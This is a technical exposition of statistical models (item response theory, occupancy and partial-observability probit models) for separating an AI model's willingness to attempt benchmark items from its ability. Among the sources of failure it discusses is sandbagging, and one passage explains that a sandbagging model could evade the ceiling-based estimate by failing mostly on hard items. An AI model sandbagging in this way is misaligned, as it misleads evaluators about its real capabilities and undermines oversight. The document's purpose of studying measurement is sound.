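# Latent-variable models for separating willingness from ability in AI benchmark data

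## What a benchmark score mixes together, and the basic models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to compare AI models. A grader marks every response, usually as right or wrong, and the marks fill a score matrix with one row per AI model and one column per item. Latent-variable models are statistical models that explain such a matrix by quantities nobody observes directly, such as an AI model's mathematical ability. Psychologists developed most of them for human examinees, and AI researchers have adopted them over the past decade. Interpreting their output as ability is difficult partly because an AI model can fail an item despite having the skill it requires.

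Under right/wrong grading, a language model can score 0 on a chemistry question that asks for the product of a reaction for several reasons. It may have lacked the knowledge to answer and named the wrong product. It may have been unsure and said it did not know, which is an abstention. It may have declined because the question looked like a request for dangerous information, which is a refusal. Or it may have given a wrong answer that it could have avoided, for instance by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. The transcript would at least show whether the model answered or declined, but the score matrix records only the 0.

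Some zeros come from the grader. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, contain errors. One is a grading rule that accepts "$7" but rejects "$7.00". After the faulty items were removed, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second place among eleven models. All of this affects the average of a row, so the textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo) calls average accuracy largely uninformative about why a system succeeds or where it fails.

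### Ability and propensity

Philosophers have long analysed "can" as a conditional, on which being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to machine learning. On their account, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions, such as a prompt format and a sampling setting, under which it reliably succeeds on the task's questions when it tries. They count a model as "trying" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing the task, and they make no claim about a will or an intention behind it. The same model often does better when the prompt includes worked examples, and the account allows for this by treating the examples as background conditions that change the model's performance but not its competence.

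Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part test of whether a model tried to do a task. The output should change when the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change does not matter. If a model is adding, it outputs 57 for 23 + 34, a different number when 23 becomes 24, and 57 again when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question also outputs 57, but its answer does not change with the numbers, so that output does not count as an attempt at addition. The evaluator discards such outputs and computes the success rate on the rest.

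This procedure would exclude a refusal of the chemistry question, since the model would probably give the same refusal for any similar reaction. It would usually exclude an "I don't know" too, though this case is less clear because the model may have worked on the problem and then stopped. Excluding outputs leaves the model's overall success rate uncertain. If a model answers 30 items out of 100, gets 27 of them right and declines the other 70, its success rate on attempts is 90%, but its rate had it attempted everything could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. Harding and Sharadin recognize this problem and advise caution wherever a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

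The avoidable wrong answer is harder to deal with. A model that works out 57 and reports 58 passes both halves of the test, because its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when the question is reworded. The test would therefore count the answer as a sincere failure. Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way to apply their definition, and they concede that behaviour alone can never settle whether an output was directed at the task. They suggest that settling this may require looking at the model's internal representations.

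*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) starts from dispositions, which are properties, like fragility, that consist in what would happen under given conditions. It writes a disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the context and properties θ of the system. Some features of the context are demands, which make the behaviour harder to carry out, such as the number of digits in an addition problem. Others are incentives, which make the system more or less inclined to produce the behaviour, such as a claim that the request is morally justified or a hint that someone is monitoring. A capability is a disposition that varies with demands, and a propensity is one that varies with incentives.

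These accounts differ mainly in how they treat trying. Harding and Sharadin include it in the definition of ability and sort outputs one by one, so a refusal counts neither for nor against the model. Voudouris and colleagues define capability without mentioning attempts, and their evaluator records how the frequency of correct answers falls as the task gets harder. If a model refuses every question about toxins, Harding and Sharadin's procedure leaves nothing to judge. Under the other account, the model's success rate is zero even on the easiest questions, which looks like inability. The evaluator then has to vary the incentives or test the model on harmless chemistry with the same structure and extrapolate. Voudouris and colleagues recommend extrapolating, but admit that finding features common to the harmless and dangerous tasks is the main scientific challenge.

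A single feature may be both a demand and an incentive, even though the two families are, as Voudouris and colleagues say, conceptually independent. For example, a longer problem is harder, but it may also make a model more likely to give up early. In that case, the curve over problem length mixes ability with willingness.

A smaller disagreement is over what counts as "the model". Harding and Sharadin mean the core function from text to next-word scores, and count system prompts and content filters as background. Voudouris and colleagues let the evaluator choose but insist that the choice be stated, since a fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile. The choice matters for refusals because, when an external filter blocks an answer, the refusal reflects the deployed product and provides little evidence about the network inside.

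Here, ability is how likely a model is to succeed on an item if it tries, following Harding and Sharadin. Willingness is how likely it is to try, and multiplying the two gives its overall chance of success. Willingness is one kind of propensity, a term that *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses for any systematic tendency to produce a particular behaviour. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. Other propensities can also distort a score. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that tries to assign staff to tasks and is good at it, but makes worse allocations because of a gender bias. Conversely, they point out that tests of propensity often pick up differences in capability when the test situations vary in difficulty.

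### The two-parameter logistic model

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the chance of success on an item from a latent trait of the test taker and properties of the item. Its standard curve is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

P(x = 1) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the cell of the score matrix, θ is the AI model's trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a > 0 is the item's discrimination. The chance of success is one half when θ equals b, and it rises more steeply around that point when a is larger. If every item has the same discrimination, the 2PL reduces to the Rasch model.

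Suppose that model A has θ = 1, model B has θ = 0, and a benchmark has three items.

| Item | a | b | Chance for model A | Chance for model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Model A's expected score is 1.88 correct answers and model B's is 1.12. Item 2 separates them best because its difficulty lies between their trait values and its discrimination is high.

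In practice, researchers estimate the parameters from the matrix. With the three items held fixed as above, a row of 1, 1, 0 gives a maximum-likelihood estimate of θ = 1.42. A row of 0, 1, 0 gives 0.50 and a row of 1, 0, 0 gives −0.42, though both have one correct answer. A correct answer on item 2 counts for more because item 2 discriminates more. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that, because of this weighting, a researcher who switches from average accuracy to IRT has adopted a different theory of what capability is, often without stating it.

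Now suppose a model could have answered item 2 but refuses. Its row changes from 1, 1, 0 to 1, 0, 0, and its estimated trait falls from 1.42 to −0.42, the same drop as if it had been unable to answer. On a benchmark with hundreds of items, a single refusal would barely lower the estimate, but frequent refusals would lower it noticeably.

Researchers adopted IRT for language models mostly to save money. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and co-workers were applying it to machine learning by 2016, and by 2024 Felipe Maia Polo and co-workers had used it to shrink language-model benchmarks about tenfold while preserving the rankings. Truong and colleagues describe a later system that chooses items adaptively, as the GRE admissions test does. Across 22 benchmarks and 172 language models, it estimated benchmark accuracy to within 2% using 1% to 18% of the items.

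*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of the current state of the method. The researchers fitted a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks, using the public results of 102 language models. They then tested six other models at many points in their training, each time choosing the items most informative at the model's current level. In the 2PL, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), which peaks where the model has an even chance of success. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, the method used fifty times fewer items than random selection and still gave steadier and more valid scores. The scores were more valid in the sense that the estimate from one benchmark better predicted a model's rank on another benchmark for the same skill. With ten items per benchmark, the average error in rank was 10.1 places, compared with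 20.0 for an earlier method of selecting items.

These results are solid, but they concern prediction. A θ that blended skill with reluctance would also carry over from one benchmark to the next if the reluctance were stable. Hofmann and colleagues also excluded models that had gone through post-training, the stage at which developers usually teach a model to refuse, because they were studying the earlier stage. Refusals therefore probably have little effect on their results, and the method's success there is weak evidence about what θ would mean for a finished chatbot.

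### Local independence

To fit the 2PL, researchers calculate the probability of a whole row by multiplying the probabilities of its cells. Model A's chance of producing 1, 1, 0 is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.47. This multiplication is valid only under local independence, the assumption that once θ is known, the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. Across a population of models, answers will correlate because strong models do well on most items. Local independence requires θ to account for all of that correlation.

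Uneven willingness breaks the independence assumption. For example, a group of models might look identical on the rest of a benchmark and each have a 0.8 chance of solving either of two chemistry items when it tries. If half of the group declines all chemistry, 40% of the group gets each item right, so independence predicts that 16% will get both right. In fact 32% do, because the models that try one item also try the other. A statistical model with a single θ can't represent willingness as a second latent variable. Reluctance spread evenly over all items is much harder to notice, because the fitted model can account for most of it with a lower θ.

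Truong and colleagues warn that estimates become biased when local independence fails, or when researchers fit one dimension to data that have several. Jo and Wilson argue that current AI systems systematically violate local independence, because a model's errors shift with the phrasing of a question, the sampling temperature and the system prompt, whereas human errors are closer to random noise. For example, a system prompt that makes a model more cautious would change many cells of a row together.

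### What the scoring key decides

In the 2PL, θ is whatever makes a 1 more likely. The scoring key determines which responses get a 1, so θ need not represent knowledge or skill. Researchers call θ mathematical ability when a mathematics benchmark gives a 1 for each correct answer. The same equation and software, applied to a list of harmful requests with a 1 for each refusal, would produce an estimate of "refusal ability". The table shows how two models, C and D, score on three chemistry requests under both keys.

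| Request | Model C | Model D | Correct = 1 (C, D) | Refusal = 1 (C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance an equation | correct | correct | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Outline a pesticide synthesis | refuses | correct | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Outline a toxic gas synthesis | refuses | wrong | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Model D ranks higher when responses are scored for correctness, and model C ranks higher when the same responses are scored for refusal. The meaning of difficulty changes along with that of θ. A difficult item is one that few models solve under the correctness key, but one that few models refuse under the refusal key.

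Researchers do fit the model in this second way. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) scores a safe response as 1, fits the 2PL and calls the result a model's "latent safety ability", but specifies that the number summarises behaviour and does not measure correctness. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits IRT models to eight safety benchmarks, covering 5,255 items and 192 AI models. It also refers to latent abilities, although it names one of its three factors "refusal strictness".

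The word "ability" can mislead readers into thinking that a model with a falling score has lost a skill. Truong and colleagues estimated the safety ability of successive 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The estimate rose from −0.63 in January to 0.99 in June, then dropped to 0.02 in November. On an item with a = 1 and b = 0, that drop would lower the chance of a safe response from 73% to about 50%. The model could have lost a skill or only become more willing to comply, and the estimate does not distinguish between the two. Truong and colleagues also exclude safety evaluation from the scope of their framework because, they argue, the correct response there depends on context and values, so their example is somewhat inconsistent with the rest of the paper.

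Voudouris and colleagues argue that most uses of IRT in AI, including those that score correct answers, are circular because the only evidence of difficulty is that models failed. Ability then becomes "whatever predicts success". They also criticize plain benchmark averages, comparing a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark to taking the temperature of tea without a theory of thermal expansion. In their analogy, someone dips in several glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark on it, then a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, finds that five of the eight indicators react, and reports a temperature of 62.5%. The number would correlate with heat, but it would also depend on which indicators happened to be available. They further object that IRT estimates shift when stronger AI systems join the sample or weaker ones leave it, although a system's capability cannot depend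 on what else the researchers tested.

Psychometricians answer the last complaint by pointing out that, if the model is correctly specified, item parameters do not depend on which test takers were in the sample, and traits do not depend on which items they took. Truong and colleagues call this invariance an aspiration, since it fails when the model's assumptions fail. Even if it held, it would not help much to separate willingness from ability, because θ would still measure whatever raises the score, and both skill and willingness raise a score based on correct answers. Voudouris and colleagues still accept IRT where an independent theory fixes the difficulty of the items in advance, as in some research on working memory.

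### Identification

Suppose a person steps onto a bathroom scale holding a suitcase, and the scale shows 90 kilograms. If the reading varies, averaging many weighings will give a precise total, but it will not show how much of the 90 kilograms is suitcase. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the kind being collected would fix it to one value, under the stated assumptions. Here the total is identified, but the split between person and suitcase is not. A single weighing without the suitcase would determine the split, assuming the person's own weight has not changed.

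An estimate of θ from ten items is imprecise, and a thousand items will make it more precise. But no number of items will fix a lack of identification. The error bars can be narrow even when willingness and ability can't be separated, because their total may be known very precisely.

The zero point of the 2PL's scale is not identified, because adding 5 to every model's θ and every item's b leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, and therefore every predicted probability. Researchers fix the zero point by convention, usually by setting the average θ to zero. This is harmless because only comparisons between models matter.

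Other identification problems do harm. Jo and Wilson add a term to the standard models for the effect of a question's phrasing, and show that the trait is then unidentifiable unless one assumes that phrasing effects average out to zero. Without that assumption, the new term can absorb the AI model's trait, the item's properties, or both. Willingness creates the same problem. An AI model that answers 60% of the items correctly may try every item and succeed on 60% of them, or it may try 75% of the items and succeed on 80% of those. If the data record only right and wrong, adding items makes the 60% estimate more precise but doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. To separate willingness from ability, a researcher needs either a further assumption or an observation made under conditions that change only one of them.

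## Success as the product of trying and being able

If w stands for an AI model's willingness on an item and p for its ability, then

P(success) = w × p

The formula assumes that an AI model never succeeds without trying. Any values of w and p whose product is 0.6 therefore fit the earlier score of 60% equally well, from w = 1 and p = 0.6, through w = 0.75 and p = 0.8, to w = 0.6 and p = 1.

Neither factor can exceed 1, so neither can be lower than the score. An AI model that scores 95% must therefore try at least 95% of the items. One that scores 5% could be trying anywhere from 5% to 100% of them, because it may be very bad at the task, or perfect at it but trying only one item in twenty.

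The same ambiguity affects a whole score matrix. If w and p may differ from cell to cell, a researcher can reproduce any matrix exactly by setting w = 1 everywhere and letting p equal each cell's chance of success. No pattern of right and wrong answers can therefore refute the claim that every AI model tried every item. The labels are also interchangeable, since w = 0.75 with p = 0.8 gives the same 0.6 chance of success as w = 0.8 with p = 0.75. Fitting a separate curve for each factor gives two sets of estimates, but nothing in the scores identifies either set as willingness.

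The formula holds for each item but can fail for averages. Suppose an AI model always tries the easier half of a benchmark and gets 90% of it right. It tries only 20% of the harder half, and 30% of those attempts succeed. Its average w and average p are both 0.6, so multiplying them predicts a score of 36%, but its actual score is 48%. Dividing the actual score by the average w gives 0.8, the success rate on the items it tried. This is higher than its average p because it mostly tried the items it was good at.

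### Adding the two traits instead

Psychometricians also use models that add traits together, which they call compensatory because a high value on one trait can make up for a low value on another. With a willingness trait ω on the same scale as the ability trait θ, the simplest version is

P(success) = σ(θ + ω − b)

For an item with b = 0 and an AI model that is very able (θ = 3) but reluctant (ω = −2), the additive formula gives a success probability of σ(1) = 0.73. If each trait has its own curve and the two results are multiplied, w = σ(−2) = 0.12 and p = σ(3) = 0.95, so the probability is 0.11. Raising θ to 10 brings the additive result close to 1, but the product cannot exceed w, which is still 0.12.

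Whether the product or the sum fits better depends on the form the reluctance takes. The product suits outright refusal, since a model that declines 88% of chemistry questions can't score above 12%, however much chemistry it knows. The sum may suit reduced effort better, since a model that cuts its reasoning short will probably lose marks on hard items but still get the easy ones right, much as if it were slightly less able.

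Adding the traits doesn't make them easier to separate. Only the sum θ + ω enters the formula, so the additive model is equivalent to an ordinary one-trait model. Giving each trait its own weight on each item would turn it into a factor model, which has its own identification problems.

The 2PL corresponds to the product with w fixed at 1. In any 2PL, including the one Hofmann and colleagues use, the curve approaches 1 as θ grows, so a sufficiently able AI model almost always succeeds. If the AI model is reluctant, the fitted θ will therefore be too low. Suppose an AI model has θ = 3 and tries 70% of all items, and a benchmark has many items at each of three difficulties, all with a = 1. The best-fitting 2PL curve then has θ = 0.82.

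| Item difficulty b | True chance of success | Chance under the fitted 2PL |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The fitted curve matches the AI model's total score but not how its successes are spread across easy and hard items. The model fails too many easy items for a system that can solve half of the hard ones. A researcher who assumes that w, the probability of trying, is constant across items can use these extra failures to estimate w separately from ability.

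### The ceiling on easy items

If an AI model is equally willing to try every item, its success rate levels off at w as items get easier. Suppose it scores 0.70 on trivially easy items, and the researcher believes that any AI model of its kind would get 98% of them right if it tried. Then p is 0.98, and w is 0.70 / 0.98, or about 0.71. The exact value of p matters little here, since any p between 0.95 and 1 puts w between 0.70 and 0.74. The researcher can then estimate ability on harder items by dividing the scores on them by 0.71.

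IRT already has a parameter for such a ceiling. The four-parameter logistic model adds a floor c and a ceiling d to the 2PL:

P(x = 1) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

The floor allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items. Psychometricians added the ceiling to allow for accidental mistakes by able test takers, so the method's main weakness is that careless slips lower the success rate on easy items, just as reluctance does. With w = 1 and a slip on 29% of items, the score in the example would still be about 0.70. That slip rate is implausible for a strong AI model doing trivial arithmetic, so a gap of this size is some evidence of reluctance. Ordinary slips could account for a score of 0.95. Even a large gap may have a mundane cause, such as a grader that rejects the AI model's answer format or a length limit that cuts off its answers.

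Published work on language models usually treats the ceiling as a property of the item. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted the four-parameter model to the answers of 114 AI models on seven benchmarks. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong AI model would match the answer key on a given item. A low d may mean that the key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the question is too hard for even the best AI models. To find wrong keys, they compared how well d = 1 and d = 0 explained the answers to each item. Of the 200 items with the strongest evidence for d = 0, 95% had a wrong key, according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from the verdicts of several strong AI models.

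*Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) also models the ceiling as a property of the item, which it calls feasibility. It compares IRT models with one to four parameters and reports no consistent improvement from adding parameters, although its own estimation method performed best with all four.

Measuring willingness would require a ceiling for each AI model instead, as in P = w σ(a(θ − b)), with one w per row of the matrix. Faulty items are then less of a problem, because they lower every model's score. If comparable AI models get 98% on the same easy items, a bad answer key can't explain why another gets 70%. But routine data cleaning can remove the items that would reveal a low w. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, about 8% of the total, because all the generative AI models gave the same answer, which was usually correct. That makes sense for studying items, since unanimous answers provide little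 information about discrimination, but in a study of willingness those items are evidence that none of the AI models was holding back on them.

Guessing also changes the calculation. If the easy items have four options and an unwilling AI model picks one at random, it gets a quarter of the untried items right. The success rate becomes w × 0.98 + (1 − w) × 0.25, and a score of 0.70 now gives w = 0.62 instead of 0.71. To estimate w, the researcher therefore has to know what the AI model does when it isn't trying.

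The most doubtful assumption is that willingness is constant. An AI model that refuses questions about toxins will usually answer trivial arithmetic, so its ceiling on arithmetic doesn't show how willing it is to answer questions about toxins. Sandbagging could also defeat the method. Suppose an AI model tries every easy item but only half of the hard ones, where its true probability of success when it tries, p, is 0.8. Its ceiling is close to 1, so the researcher mistakes its score of 0.4 on the hard items for its ability. Failing mostly on hard items looks like real weakness, so a sandbagging model would have good reason to fail this way.

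### Repeated samples and the occupancy model

Asking the same question several times is another way to separate the factors, provided that the AI model either always tries an item or never does, while its success varies from one sample to the next. Under that assumption, if the model gets an item right once, it must try that item every time, so its failures on that item reflect ability alone.

Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many sites a species occupies when observers sometimes miss it. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) proposed the standard model. Observers visit each site several times and record whether they detect the species (1) or not (0). Let ψ be the proportion of sites that are occupied and p the chance of detecting the species on one visit to an occupied site, which is assumed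 constant. A site with the record 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 must be occupied, so this record has probability ψ(1 − p)p(1 − p)p(1 − p). A site with the record 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 could be empty, or observers could have missed the species on all five visits, so this record has probability ψ(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − ψ). The estimates of ψ and p are the values that make the full set of records most probable.

In one application, volunteers listened for American toads at 29 wetland sites near Washington and Baltimore and heard them at ten (34%). The model estimated that toads were present at 49% of the sites. For spring peepers, a small frog, the correction was much smaller, from 83% to 85%, because volunteers rarely missed them.

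On a benchmark, each item plays the part of a site and each sampled answer that of a visit. Trying corresponds to occupancy, so w replaces ψ, and a correct answer corresponds to a detection. Suppose an AI model is willing to try 60% of the items and has p = 0.5 on each of those. With two samples per item, the proportions are:

| Result over two samples | Calculation | Proportion of items |
|---|---|---|
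| Both right | 0.6 × 0.25 | 0.15 |
| One right | 0.6 × 0.50 | 0.30 |
| None right | 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 | 0.55 |

A researcher can recover p and w from the last column alone. Among the items that the AI model tries, the ratio of "both right" to "one right" is p / [2(1 − p)]. Here the ratio is 0.5, so p = 0.5 and w = 0.15 / p² = 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. In practice, two samples are rarely enough. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, two visits gave reasonable estimates only when the chance of detection was at least 0.5, whereas five visits were enough at 0.3.

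The calculation also assumes that every attempted item has the same p, which no real benchmark satisfies. Suppose instead that the AI model tries every item, so that w = 1, and that p varies across items according to a Beta(0.75, 1.75) distribution. This is a smooth distribution between 0 and 1 in which about 27% of the items have a success chance below 0.1. The proportion with both samples right is the average of p²:

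(0.75 × 1.75) / (2.5 × 3.5) = 0.15

The average of p is 0.75 / 2.5 = 0.30, so the proportion with exactly one right is 2 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.30, and the remaining 0.55 have none right. All three proportions are the same as before, so the same results could come from an AI model that doesn't attempt 40% of the benchmark or from one that attempts everything but is likely to fail much of it.

A third sample would distinguish these two explanations, since exactly two of three answers would be right on 22.5% of items in the first case and 17.5% in the second. But it would not rule out w = 1. If 40% of the items are impossible for the AI model and the rest have p = 0.5, the results match those of the unwilling AI model for any number of samples. An item that the AI model never gets right may be one that it won't try or one that it can't do.

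Leaving out impossible items would not necessarily solve this, because the equivalent step fails in the closely related problem of estimating the size of an animal population from repeated captures. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) found that different reasonable assumptions about how catchable the animals are can predict nearly identical data from populations of very different sizes. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example with six rounds of trapping in which two different distributions of catchability produce exactly the same records for the captured animals, even though every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point. For every 100 animals caught, one distribution implies that 22 were never caught and the other implies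 15. On a benchmark, the animals never caught would be items that the AI model tried six times without success.

*Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (Royle, 2006) extends the result to occupancy. With T visits, the data depend on ψ and the distribution of p only through the products of ψ and each of the distribution's first T moments, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to the power T. If these moments for one distribution are all c times those for another, the two distributions can give exactly the same probabilities for the data, with different values of ψ. To see how much this matters for distributions that ecologists use, Royle took a true occupancy of 0.75, five visits and a mostly low chance of detection, and found the closest match under other assumptions.

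| Assumed form of p across sites | Implied occupancy | No detections | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal (the truth) | 0.75 | 0.630 | 0.222 | 0.097 |
| Beta | 0.91 | 0.630 | 0.223 | 0.096 |
| Two groups of sites | 0.62 | 0.630 | 0.222 | 0.097 |
| The same everywhere | 0.51 | 0.630 | 0.205 | 0.122 |

The first three rows are almost identical apart from occupancy. With 200 sites, a goodness-of-fit test would reject the beta assumption about 5% of the time, no more often than it would reject the true model. The problem also arose in a survey of real birds, in which observers visited 50 roadside stops eleven times and found tree swallows at 58% of them. Three models that fitted these data almost equally well gave occupancy estimates of 67%, 78% and 92%.

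Other statisticians have defended these methods, but only by adding assumptions or giving up a point estimate. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that population size is identified within commonly used families of distributions. Link accepts that it can be, but objects that researchers rarely have grounds for choosing one family over another. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, left the distribution unspecified and showed that, with a suitable likelihood, estimates of the undetected share converge to the sharpest lower bound the data allow.

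Repeated samples also give a useful lower bound on willingness in benchmarks. In the two-sample example, w times the average of p is 0.30, and w times the average of p² is 0.15. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so 0.15 / w ≥ (0.30 / w)², and therefore w ≥ 0.6. The simple occupancy model thus gives the lowest willingness compatible with the data. The samples can show that an AI model tries at least 60% of the items, but not that it leaves any untried.

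Royle found that the problem shrinks when the chance of detection is well above zero. When he again used five visits but made the chance of detection higher and less variable, the competing assumptions gave occupancy estimates between 0.69 and 0.79, for a true value of 0.75. He concluded that ecologists should deal with heterogeneity when they design a survey, because complex models can't repair the data afterwards. A benchmark researcher could follow this advice by choosing items that the AI model would probably solve if it tried, but this requires independent evidence of its ability, such as the results of similar AI models.

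In their occupancy model, MacKenzie and colleagues also assume that occupancy doesn't change between visits. Language models can easily violate this assumption because they usually generate answers with some randomness, so a model may refuse a question in one sample and answer it in the next. If it decides afresh each time, with w = 0.6 and p = 0.5, every sample has an independent 0.3 chance of success. Its results then have the same distribution as those of a model that always tries and has p = 0.3, however many samples the researcher takes.

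Simple occupancy models also assume that observers never record a species where it is absent. *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors* (Royle and Link, 2006) warns that even a low rate of false detections can severely bias occupancy estimates. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice items have the same effect. In the running example, suppose the AI model guesses at random among four options on the 40% of items that it doesn't try. It then gets both samples right on 17.5% of items and one right on 45%. The simple occupancy calculation gives w = 0.91 instead of the true value of 0.6.

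### Conditions that change only one factor

MacKenzie and colleagues also fitted a version of their model in which occupancy depended on habitat and detection depended on air temperature. Temperature on the night of a visit can affect whether a frog calls, but not whether frogs live in the pond that season. The assumption that an observed condition affects one factor and not the other is called an exclusion restriction.

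Economists have studied the same kind of problem for joint decisions. *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit* (Poirier, 2014) summarizes a model Dale Poirier analysed in 1980, which has two yes/no variables but lets the researcher observe only their product. *The Cost of Partial Observability in the Bivariate Probit Model* (Ho, 1982) describes the example that motivated the model, in which a trainee stays with a company after training only if the company offers a job and the trainee wants one. The data show who stayed, but not which side said no when someone left.

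Each decision in Poirier's model has its own equation. The company makes an offer if xβ₁ + ε₁ > 0 and the trainee wants the job if xβ₂ + ε₂ > 0. Here x lists observed characteristics such as age and company size, β₁ and β₂ are weights, and ε₁ and ε₂ are normally distributed random terms that may be correlated. If they are uncorrelated, the chance that the trainee stays is

P(stays) = Φ(xβ₁) × Φ(xβ₂)

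where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shaped curve much like σ. This is the formula w × p with each factor tied to observed conditions. For a language model, the first equation would describe trying and the second would describe succeeding.

Statisticians disagree about whether the two equations need different variables. Ho showed that the parameters are generally identified even when both equations contain the same variables, except in what she calls perverse cases, such as when none of the variables has any effect or the two equations have equal weights. Méango and Mourifié studied a different two-equation probit model. They disputed an earlier paper's claim that this model needs no exclusion restriction (a variable that appears in only one of the equations), and proved that the model is identified when there is one. According to *bivariate probit with partial observability*, a help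 page for the statistics program Stata, Poirier's model is particularly difficult to estimate when both equations contain the same variables, and may not be identified.

Practical experience also supports caution, because a model can satisfy an exclusion restriction and still fail to produce a usable estimate. *Bivariate Probit with Partial Observability* (Guggisberg and Romana, 2019), a manual for software that fits Poirier's model, suggests putting variables into one equation and leaving them out of the other when estimation fails. Its example models whether a woman has a job that pays at least a certain wage. With education, age, children and other income in the first equation and only education in the second, the standard estimation crashes, even though several variables already appear in only one equation. The manual marks this model as likely unidentified. The version that works adds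 work experience and city residence to the second equation.

A small example shows what exclusion restrictions contribute and what they leave open. Suppose a researcher gives a language model short and long problems, under a neutral instruction and an encouraging one. Assume that the instruction affects only willingness and the length affects only ability. The success rates are:

| | Long problems | Short problems |
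|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Encouraging instruction | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Encouragement doubles the success rate on both long and short problems, so it doubles willingness, w. Ability, p, is 50% higher on short problems than on long ones. But the table doesn't determine the levels of w and p. The AI model's willingness could rise from 0.4 to 0.8, with an ability of 0.5 on long problems and 0.75 on short ones. The table fits equally well if willingness rises from 0.5 to 1 and ability is 0.4 on long problems and 0.6 on short ones. Multiplying every w by some number and dividing every p by the same number leaves the success rates unchanged, provided that no probability exceeds 1.

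With enough items, a researcher could use the table to tell whether the product or the additive model fits better. Given the other three cells, the product model predicts a success rate of 0.60 for short problems with encouragement, and the additive model predicts 0.53. A good match to the product model would not prove that the instruction affects only willingness, because any two influences that multiply the success rate would produce the same pattern.

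To find the levels of willingness and ability, the researcher needs a condition in which one of them is known to be 1, or an assumption about the shape of the curves. If the encouraging instruction makes the AI model try every item, its ability is 0.4 on long problems and 0.6 on short ones. Poirier's model relies on the shape of the curves. Suppose there are three levels of encouragement, and the success rates on one kind of problem are 12.7%, 40% and 67.3%. If ability p is 0.8, the values of willingness w are 0.159, 0.5 and 0.841, which are the heights of the cumulative normal curve at −1, 0 and 1. If p is 1, w equals the success rate, and the corresponding points are −1.14, −0.25 and 0.45. A researcher who assumes that each level adds an equal amount to the equation for trying must conclude that p = 0.8. But if the second increase in encouragement was slightly weaker than the first, p =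 1 fits perfectly. An estimate that depends on this assumption deserves little trust, because nobody knows how to space instructions evenly on such a scale.

Several conditions could serve as exclusion restrictions for a language model. An evaluator could change the instruction or the penalty for wrong answers, hoping to change willingness alone. Making a problem harder in a controlled way, such as adding digits to a sum, might change ability alone. An evaluator could also compare a dangerous question with a harmless one that needs the same skill, as Voudouris and colleagues recommend. Suppose the language model tries every harmless chemistry question and scores 0.80. If it has the same ability on the dangerous questions but scores 0.20, then w = 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for those questions.

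Each of these conditions may affect both factors. If the dangerous questions are harder than their harmless counterparts and p is 0.4, the same score of 0.20 gives w = 0.5. Adding digits may lower willingness as well as ability. An instruction to work carefully may lead to longer reasoning and so to better attempts. If it raises p from 0.6 to 0.75 while w stays at 0.8, the score rises from 48% to 60%, and a researcher who relies on the exclusion restriction will conclude that willingness rose by a quarter. Researchers usually can't detect this mistake from the scores alone, so they have to justify a restriction from knowledge of how the condition works.

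Even when Poirier's model is identified, its estimates can be very imprecise. Ho compared them with the estimates researchers could get by observing both decisions, and found that the loss of precision was quite high. The loss is smaller when fewer cases are ambiguous, which on a benchmark means fewer failures. It also falls sharply once the researcher observes anything about the separate decisions, and the first piece of information helps the most. For a language model, that could be a record of which failures were non-answers.

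## Factor analysis of scores across many models and benchmarks

The additive formula becomes a factor model once each item has its own weights for ability and willingness. Psychologists have used factor models for over a century to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. The method starts from the correlations between scores and looks for a few latent dimensions, called factors, that could have produced them. With two uncorrelated factors, it describes an AI model's standardized score on a benchmark as

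score = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + error

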